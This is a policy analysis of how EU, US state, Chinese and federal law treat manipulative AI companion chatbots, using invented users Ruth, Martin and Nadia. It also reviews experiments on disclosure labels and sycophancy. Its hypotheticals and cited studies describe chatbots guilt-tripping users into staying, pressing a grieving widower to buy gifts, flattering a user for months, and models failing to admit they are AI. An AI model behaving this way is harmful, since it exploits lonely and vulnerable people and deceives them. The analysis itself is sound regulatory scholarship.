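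The list of groups is closed. Extreme poverty counts as a specific situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. This is a notable gap for companion apps, whose most receptive customers are often lonely. However, the European Commission says Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of loneliness.

### Three cases

Consider three users, two of them new and all invented.

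- Ruth tells Tom, her AI companion, that she needs to sleep. Tom replies that he will be sad without her, and she stays for another ten minutes.
- Martin is a lonely widower of 52. His companion says it feels neglected when he stops buying it virtual gifts, and the app sends these messages on the evenings when he sounds saddest. In four months he spends €6,000, most of his savings.
- Nadia complains to a general-purpose assistant about her sister and her friends. For eight months it agrees that they have treated her badly. She stops seeing them and becomes depressed.

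| Element | Ruth | Martin | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Yes | Only if the flattery is more than incidental |
| Substantially impaired decision | Doubtful | Probably | Hard to pin down |
| Vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) | None | None, unless he is also disabled or in debt, for example | None |
| Significant harm | No | Probably | Yes, if the depression is serious |
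| Causal link | Clear for the ten minutes | Fairly clear | Disputed |
| Likely result | Not prohibited | Prohibited | Uncertain |

Ruth's case fails mainly because the harm, ten minutes of lost sleep, is minor and reversible. Tom's line may well be manipulative, and may also be deceptive, since he claims a feeling that the company presumably does not believe he has. The answer could change if Tom pleaded every night until Ruth was ill from exhaustion, because under the guidelines short-lived effects may become significant if frequent.

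The legal outcome could also change if Ruth were 13. The guidelines include the example of a humanlike system that simulates emotions in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they use it. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for children and says that a risk of harm acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for them. A regulator would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

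Martin's case is the strongest. The European Commission describes a very similar case, in which a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Martin lost most of his savings, which is a serious financial harm. If he had spent only €60, the same messages would probably be lawful under Article 5. The company's best defence is that he enjoyed giving the gifts, as other people enjoy an expensive hobby. The timing of the messages weakens that defence, because a company that only wanted to please him would have no reason to wait until he was sad.

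Nadia may have suffered the worst injury, yet her case is the hardest to prove. Nobody can point to one decision that the assistant distorted, because she drifted away from her friends over dozens of evenings when she did not call them. The guidelines help a little because they refer to changed behaviour as well as decisions. The company could reply that it had tested for sycophancy, that the remaining flattery was incidental, and that Nadia was depressed because she had lost her job. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues would help the regulator only a little, because they tested single flattering replies and single conversations, not eight months of them.

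A regulator has one advantage over a plaintiff, which is that statistics may show that a chatbot was likely to harm some of its users even when they cannot show whether it harmed a particular person. However, the regulator would need those statistics, and the company holds most of the data.

### Is the threshold too high?

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". Other critics object that the ban overlooks psychological and cumulative harm, and that a company's purpose is too hard to prove. Some of these objections apply more to earlier drafts of the Act than to the final text.

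As the EU AI Act was drafted, its ban on manipulation was extended to more techniques and no longer required proof of purpose, but it came to require more severe harm. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques, and only when a system used them "in order to" distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments by the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. A 2023 draft reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) already referred to "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour and required significant harm, whereas the first proposal had required only physical or psychological harm, with no stated minimum.

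The objection about purpose is therefore mostly out of date, although "purposefully" remains in the text and a court could read the word more literally than the Commission does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written in 2023 while the law was still a draft, asked for clear definitions of manipulative and deceptive techniques. That request still matters because the definitions exist only in non-binding guidelines.

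The ban clearly covers psychological harm and, as written, also covers harm that accumulates. Joshua Krook accepts this in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, but doubts that the law will prevent the damage a chatbot can do by reinforcing someone's low mood over months or years. His doubt is more about proving the harm than about the law's wording, and Nadia's case suggests that he is right. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the same difficulty with a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed the child and promises always to be there, since none of these messages looks harmful alone.

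The guidelines also give most developers of companion apps little help in judging whether the ban applies to them. The Commission illustrates psychological harm with a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. It treats a humanlike companion that makes users more engaged, but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, as outside the ban. Most companion apps fall somewhere between these two examples.

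There is still a good case for a narrow ban. The European Commission calls for a narrow reading of Article 5 because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. A broad reading might catch a chatbot that nags its users to stop smoking, or an advertisement that merely stirs emotion. In the British trials, warm AI did no detectable harm to average emotional health, which is another reason for caution.

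The narrow ban makes most sense as one of several laws, with the others covering lesser wrongs. How well this combination works depends on whether those other laws apply to conversations like Ruth's and whether anybody enforces them.

### What a chatbot must disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act applies without proof of harm. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must label them. A separate duty covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a voice or a face. Ruth would have to be told if an app detected sadness in her voice, but this rule would not require that if the app detected it in her typed messages.

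These disclosures help most against impersonation, such as a bot that imitates a relative's voice to ask for money. They help much less with attachment, because very few users of companion apps mistake the character for a person. Article 50 also does not require a company to disclose what it trained the chatbot to achieve. Ruth would learn that Tom is software, but not that training had favoured replies that kept users talking.

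A visible label does not make manipulation lawful. The European Commission says that labels can reduce the risk of deception, but that a chatbot may still distort people's behaviour despite them, in which case Article 5 may apply. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues supports this view, because labels had no significant effect on people's choices.

### Consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by businesses towards consumers. The test is whether a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The practice need not cause significant harm, and accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

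Ruth's case looks different under this test. Tom's plea could be an unfair practice because it is likely to keep an average user in the app, and the Commission's guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A regulator would still have to show that the plea was misleading or put undue pressure on her. Martin's case is easier. The directive lists, as a sign of aggressive practices, knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, and bereavement would probably qualify.

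The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One entry prohibits telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in jeopardy if they do not buy. Legislators evidently had doorstep salesmen in mind, but an AI companion makes much the same appeal when it tells a user that it will fade away unless they renew their subscription. The entry probably does not cover this, because the companion is not the trader and has no livelihood, so a regulator would have to rely on the general test.

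Consumer law also closes part of the gap that Article 50 leaves. Concealing the commercial intent of a practice can be a misleading omission, so a chatbot that recommends a book because the publisher paid for it cannot lawfully pose as a neutral adviser. But the directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it may not cover a bot that secretly argues for a new road on behalf of a construction company without selling anything to the people who read it.

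### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces, or from otherwise impairing users' ability to make free and informed decisions. But it exempts practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers, which removes many of the obvious cases. It also applies only to online platforms, meaning services such as TikTok that store what users provide and distribute it to the public. A private conversation with an AI companion generally does not fit that definition, although a public gallery where users share their characters might.

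The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to their users' physical and mental wellbeing, which can include risks from endless scroll and the ranking of posts. In 2025, the Commission issued further guidelines on protecting minors, which address default settings, recommendation systems, certain AI features and practices that can lead to addictive behaviour. The Digital Services Act itself mentions behavioural addiction only in its introductory recitals. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text in two proposals from autumn 2026, the KIDS Act, which concerns minors, and the Digital Fairness Act.

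### The AI Act in December 2026

In June 2026 the Council of member states gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, a package amending the EU's AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Its main changes delay some compliance deadlines, ease duties for smaller organisations, and widen the restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a European research project. The package did not postpone the manipulation ban, which had already applied for more than a year.

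Critics disagree about whether the Act was originally too weak or too strong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers it too burdensome, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time. She objects to the demanding rules for high-risk systems, while BEUC objects to the weak protection against manipulation, so both could be right.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including a user's relative or a consumer group. If a case affects several countries, the Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited. It is unclear whether any authority has used the manipulation ban against a chatbot. Counting fines would not fully measure the ban's effect, because a company may quietly change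 its product after a regulator's first letter.

The European Policy Centre, a think tank, argues in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that proving manipulation in court takes years, and that companies meanwhile introduce new manipulative features faster than regulators can respond. Chatbots can make this worse, since an update may change how a chatbot behaves before investigators finish reading the old transcripts.

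### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states can still change it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly 20 obligations for digital services. Traders would have to comply 12 months after the regulation entered into force, so even if legislators agreed in 2027, the rules would not apply until 2028.

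Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would cover companion apps as well as platforms and would not require significant harm. It would also blacklist certain designs as always unfair, and the Commission could extend the list without a new law. An app is an interface, and its messages are arguably part of how the company operates it, although the drafters seem to have had buttons and menus in mind. If courts accepted that argument about messages, Tom's farewell could be unlawful even though it took only ten minutes of Ruth's time.

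Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome two clarifications that would also matter here. The proposal states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, and that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only because of their age or a disability. The misfortune or circumstance must still be grave enough to impair judgement, so the proposal would protect Martin after his wife's death more clearly than someone who is simply lonely.

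Companion apps would also have to show what items cost in real money, so Ruth would see a price in euros beside the forty gems for Tom's voice message. Apps would have to disable paid virtual currencies for minors until a parent approved them. The proposal would restrict advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising omits that ban.

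The proposal is weaker on addictive design. It would let users disable features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. Most people leave default settings alone, and someone who already finds an app hard to put down may be among the least likely to look for the option. Such an option also suits feeds better than AI companions, because a companion's needy manner runs through everything it writes and is not a separate feature like autoplay.

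The new law may change enforcement more than it changes the list of prohibitions. Under the accompanying rules, the Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, instead of relying on national authorities to coordinate. Its impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that this figure includes the value of lost time. Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, does not count a loss of ten minutes, however many people experience it.

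## Laws on companion chatbots

Many American states regulate companion chatbots as a type of product. Their statutes list what a chatbot must or must not do, so a regulator can act without proving significant harm, unlike under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws at the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added much stricter rules for minors.

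### Which chatbots count as companions

New York's first law, from 2025, defines AI companions narrowly. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the statute joins these with "and", the maker of a companion app that never asks unprompted emotional questions could argue that the law does not cover the app.

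California's first law, SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska do not require a relationship. According to Tobey and colleagues, they cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

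The difference matters for Nadia, the hypothetical user from the last section who spent eight months complaining to a general-purpose assistant about her sister and friends.

| Definition | Is Nadia's assistant covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Probably not | The company can say it designed and marketed the assistant for other purposes |
| California | Probably | The assistant can meet social needs, and she does not use it only for work |
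| Connecticut and four other states | Yes | It simulates conversation |
| New York, October 2026 | Yes | It gives ongoing, adaptive replies |

New York's 2025 law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A general assistant marketed this way can therefore remain exempt even if users confide in it. California exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service and productivity, which makes it much harder for a general assistant to qualify.

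Lawyers have worried that California's definition of a companion chatbot is too broad or too narrow. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that it might cover harmless virtual assistants, while JCOTS reports concern that the exemptions might let mainstream providers avoid the law. The legislature evidently expects the definition to cover ChatGPT, because it reused the wording in a second law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI.

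A narrow definition of "companion chatbot" misses most of the conduct that worries legislators. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, people who turned to AI for company or support mostly used general-purpose AI. A broad definition covers general-purpose assistants used this way, but it may also cover a language tutor that nobody confides in.

### The twelve laws by duty

The table shows the position that Tobey and colleagues found in September, before New York passed its second law.

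| Duty | States | A notably strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | All 12 | Washington: the chatbot must not claim to any user that it is human |
| Give minors extra protection | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) | Connecticut: no companions for minors if certain harms are foreseeable |
| Limit engagement techniques and emotional manipulation | Generally the same 10, for minors | – |
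| Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | All 12 | Oregon: further intervention, based on clinical expertise, if the user still expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Stop the chatbot from posing as a mental health professional | Several | Colorado: also covers dietitians and attorneys |

The disclosure duties vary more than the table shows. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another every three hours, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, or if the company knows that the user is a minor. Summaries of Connecticut's law differ on how often notices must appear. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, whereas DLA Piper (2026) reports every hour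 for everyone.

The rules against manipulation typically require companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from offering points for longer use or discouraging a child from asking adults for help. Most apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

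Older laws may already cover some false professional claims by chatbots. JCOTS notes that Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, among other things. The rule also covers romantic and erotic interaction, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Read literally, it could keep minors from using almost any general-purpose chatbot, since a company can easily foresee that a persistent teenager might get one to write a love scene. A more forgiving reading would consider only what the chatbot can do with its safeguards on. California's legislature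 passed a bill with a similar test in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

### California's second law

Newsom signed the law named after Adam Raine, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. For users under 18, a companion chatbot must start with four settings that only a parent can change:

- It does not use earlier conversations in later ones, although those aged 16 and 17 may reopen a stored chat.
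- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
- The child can spend at most two hours a day on the company's companion chatbots.

The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". If Ruth were 15, Tom could not tell her that he would be sad without her, and he could not send his message at ten past nine. The app could still sell her gems for a voice message, as long as Tom did not present the purchase as necessary to continue their relationship.

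Under California's statute, a company facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of alerting a parent. If the company later learns that the child has seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable. Some coverage overstates the duty to alert parents. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert them when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

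Unless the legislature corrects the timing, California's chatbot law also seems likely to protect minors less in the first half of 2027 than it does now. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the deletion would apply from then, but the new protections start on 1 July 2027.

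Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and pay for an independent audit by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The delay probably applies to many specialist companion apps, including some that use the emotional pressure the law is meant to stop.

### New York's unsafe features

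New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill passed the Assembly unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Its sponsor developed it with Common Sense Media and the state attorney general's office, which will enforce it (New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*).

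The statute, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Several concern plainly dangerous output, such as promoting suicide, encouraging a child to keep secrets or producing sexually explicit material. One covers output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The most novel restrict the ordinary means by which a chatbot seems like a friend. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

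- suggest that it is human or alive, or that it experiences human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present anything as its own opinion or make an emotional appeal
- flatter the user or be sycophantic
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before

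The attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

These rules apply well beyond companion apps. The ban on suggesting that the chatbot is a human character includes fictional characters, so a history lesson in which a pupil interviews a chatbot playing Napoleon might break it. A chatbot that calls itself "your maths tutor" arguably claims a professional relationship. Chatbots for research and technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects, which rules out general assistants. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several of the categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's flattery rule is easier to apply because it allows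 praise that fits the occasion and requires only reasonable measures.

New York's memory rule may also have an unintended effect. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, the rule appears to bar the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, even to respond more carefully. California's ban on memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

The New York law will also affect adults, because a company may offer these features to a user only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. If Ruth lived in New York, the app would have to check her age before Tom could tell her that he had missed her.

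### Dates and enforcement

| Law | Takes effect | Who can enforce it | Penalties or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone whom a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors; children who suffer harm, or their parents | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; actual damages for families |
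| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and surrender of profits |

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025. Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, and its rules on companion chatbots start on 1 January 2027. JCOTS says that Connecticut's law is modelled on SB 243 and that most such proposals include enforcement by the state's attorney general.

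Families in California must prove more under SB 1119 than under SB 243. They must show actual harm, either serious emotional distress or a financial loss of more than $1,000. New York's second law gives families no new right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of staff and handle many other consumer problems. New York's statute also does not specify whether a hundred flattering messages count as one violation or a hundred, a difference of almost $2.5 million at the maximum penalty.

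### China's draft measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January 2026. The draft defined these services as systems that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and engage in emotional interaction with people through text, images, audio or video. It applied to services for the general public in China and excluded research and internal company use. Nadia's assistant would probably have qualified, regardless of its intended purpose, if its replies to her complaints counted as emotional interaction.

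Most American limits on manipulation protect only minors, but the Chinese draft also covered adults. It required providers to monitor users for signs of harmful use and intervene. In some cases where a user seemed at risk of self-harm, a human operator had to take over the conversation. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. At that rate, an app with 10 million weekly users would need enough staff to talk to as many as 15,000 of them a week.

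The draft protected privacy by requiring providers to get users' explicit consent before training on their conversations, whereas the large American companies generally train on consumers' chats unless people object. But it also weakened privacy by requiring providers to watch for dependence, which they cannot do without analysing intimate conversations.

The draft also prohibited content that the authorities consider harmful to national interests or the social order, and required training data to reflect "core socialist values". The rules might therefore both protect users from addictive companions and stop them from discussing politics with a chatbot.

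### Federal action in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and the company now called SpaceXAI to explain how they test their chatbots' safety, limit harm to children and inform parents of the risks. The inquiry gathers information and does not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

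Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS, but members had introduced several bills:

- The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require companies to verify the age of everyone who uses one.
- The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which passed the House of Representatives, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, offer minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours.
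- The SAFE BOTs Act would impose similar duties and commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from regulating the same matters.

If the SAFE BOTs Act became law, its reminder after three hours might replace California's one-hour limit. Any bill not enacted by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

President Trump has also tried to discourage state rules. His December 2025 executive order objects to state laws he considers obstacles to a national AI policy, but exempts child safety protections. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of the exemption. This may be one reason the new laws do so little for adults like Martin, the widower who spent most of his savings on virtual gifts.

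### Free speech and age checks

The court in Garcia's case left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and JCOTS thought it too early to predict free-speech challenges to the new laws. New York's bans on opinions and flattery look more exposed to such challenges than a two-hour daily limit, because they depend on the content of each reply. The state could respond that simulated affection towards a child is closer to a misleading sales technique than to an argument. This reasoning is persuasive for a reply such as "I missed you", but much less so for an opinion about a film.

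Age checks also create a privacy problem, because a company has to learn something about every user to protect minors. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) objects that these checks force chatbot companies to collect more personal information. The risk is greater for companion apps than for most websites, since a leak could link users' names to their most private conversations.

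An app can estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of asking for documents, but some estimates will be wrong. If an app has a million adult users and 100,000 minors, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly, it will treat 5,000 minors as adults and 50,000 adults as minors. Those adults must then prove their age or use a children's chatbot.

New York tries to limit how much privacy users lose to age checks. Companies must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must delete the data immediately after the check. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that the age checks in an earlier version contradict the bill's own standard of actual knowledge. The signed law still contains both the checks and the standard. It defines a covered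 minor as someone the company knows to be under 18, but does not let a company avoid the restrictions by remaining ignorant.

California relies mainly on an age range that the phone's operating system or app store sends to the app. This resembles Ambrose's preferred solution, a "child flag" that parents set once on a child's device. Companies in California can also skip the age check and give everyone the children's protections. Adults would then keep their privacy but face a daily limit, unless the company had actual knowledge that they were not children.

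### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

Ambrose also argues that bans and time limits cut children off from useful tools. The argument is strongest for a teenager who has no friends nearby and cannot confide in his parents. In the student trial, texting a peer reduced loneliness more than a chatbot did, but someone with no peer to text doesn't have that option. JCOTS finds little scientific evidence about minors specifically, so neither side can show how many benefit.

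The laws leave some room for support. SB 1119 lets a chatbot give a child information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and it waives the duty to warn a parent of an imminent threat if the warning would risk serious harm to the child. But only a parent with a linked account can relax the time limits, so a child whose parents take no interest in what he does online gets at most two hours a day. New York's law would let a chatbot answer a child who says he is lonely, but would not let it ask him the next day how he was feeling.

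### Many rules, and who wrote the exemptions

Legislators in 34 states proposed around 100 chatbot bills in 2026. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would be expensive to follow and would not protect children well. A company can often comply everywhere by adopting the strictest rule, but then a state such as New York in effect sets the rules for children in Ohio. The company can also make different versions for different states, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. *AB 2023*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a bill parallel to SB 1119, records the American Innovators Network's objection that costs would be disproportionate for start-ups and the Children's Advocacy Institute's view that the bill is too weak.

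Supporters of state laws can reply that Congress has had the chance to set a national standard. The laws also differ less than the number of bills suggests. Tobey and colleagues found the same four broad principles across the twelve laws. Variation may even help, since researchers could compare teenagers in states with different limits.

Some large companies have supported chatbot regulation or tried to shape it. OpenAI supported SB 1119, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2026). *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Similar changes to SB 243, made by legislators at the industry's request, led many of the advocacy groups that originally supported the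 bill to withdraw their endorsements. The amendments exempted certain smart speakers and video game characters, for instance.

Some exemptions are sensible. Requiring a suicide protocol for a bot that only tracks parcels would protect nobody. Exemptions are a problem when they depend on how a company markets a product that people can use for anything. JCOTS suggests basing them on a demonstrated record of safeguards or on the chatbot's structure, for example if it cannot remember a user from one conversation to the next. A homework helper without that memory could then qualify, but Nadia's assistant could not qualify on that ground because it remembers her sister.

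## Design measures and the evidence for them

Many American states now require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software, and California and New York have added limits on chatbot memory for minors. Companies have also introduced safeguards. Researchers have tested reminders and warnings in large experiments, but they have hardly tested break prompts, time limits or features that direct users back to human contact.

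### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A reminder is a notice, shown at the start of a chat or every few hours, that the chatbot is not a person. Legislators hope that people who keep this in mind will be harder to manipulate and slower to become attached to the chatbot.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think this hope rests on a misunderstanding of why people get attached. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their observation that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to. Many confide in a chatbot because software will not judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens closeness, so a reminder might strengthen the bond. It might also make an isolated person feel more alone by repeating that their only confidant is not human. In the most extreme cases, the researchers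 warn, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two call for studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them.

Experimental evidence supports the claim that users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot shifted the views of people who saw no label by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the views of people who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label by 13.1 points. In every group, 98 or 99% knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

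A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. Knowing a chatbot's goal therefore seems to help much more than just knowing that it is an AI. The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure worked. The effect may also fade once people have seen such notices many times, and it depends on the company describing its aims truthfully. For a companion app, the equivalent might be a notice that training had favoured replies that kept people chatting, but nobody seems to have tried this.

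Warnings about flattery had less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real dispute from their own lives. The chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it a little less, but they remained about as sure that they had been right and were no more willing to apologise. The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. People felt just as understood with the warning as without it, and it may have failed because they still enjoyed being agreed with.

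Reminders can also fail because the model doesn't give them. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models admit to being AI when users ask. It reports that a longer description of a role-play character made models less likely to admit it, and that an added instruction to disclose worked in some settings but not others. A company would do better to put the notice in the app's interface than to rely on the character to deliver it.

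None of these experiments followed anyone who had talked to the same companion for months, so they leave open whether reminders distress such people.

### Breaks and time limits

A break prompt suggests that the user stop, and a time limit ends the session. Both are meant to reduce lost sleep and time taken from other people. They provide a stopping point that an AI companion otherwise lacks because it never gets tired.

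No published trial seems to have tested prompts or time limits on a companion app. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a European Policy Centre paper, cites an average of 93 minutes a day for Character.AI users. On most such days, a prompt set for three hours would not appear, and California's coming two-hour limit for minors would not reduce use. These measures therefore mainly affect the heaviest users. That is reasonable if harm is concentrated among them, but the French trial suggests that even moderate use can reduce the time people spend with others.

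A prompt to take a break is easy to dismiss, and people get used to warnings they see often. The chatbot can also undo the prompt by saying it has "one more thing" to tell the user, who may well stay to hear it. A hard limit is more difficult to ignore, but a user can open a rival app, and a limit that takes effect during a crisis cuts someone off at the worst moment. A useful trial would assign limits at random and record people's sleep and their total time on all apps, not just on the one with the limit.

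### A less needy manner and a shorter memory

A developer can change how a chatbot talks by training it to stop claiming feelings and experiences, flatter less and stop pressing users to stay when they say goodbye. This measure targets attachment and guilt, and has better evidence than time limits do. In the British trials, people became less attached to the more formal versions, found them about as helpful and were no worse off emotionally. A less warm manner may also improve advice, because an earlier study that Ibrahim and colleagues cite found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

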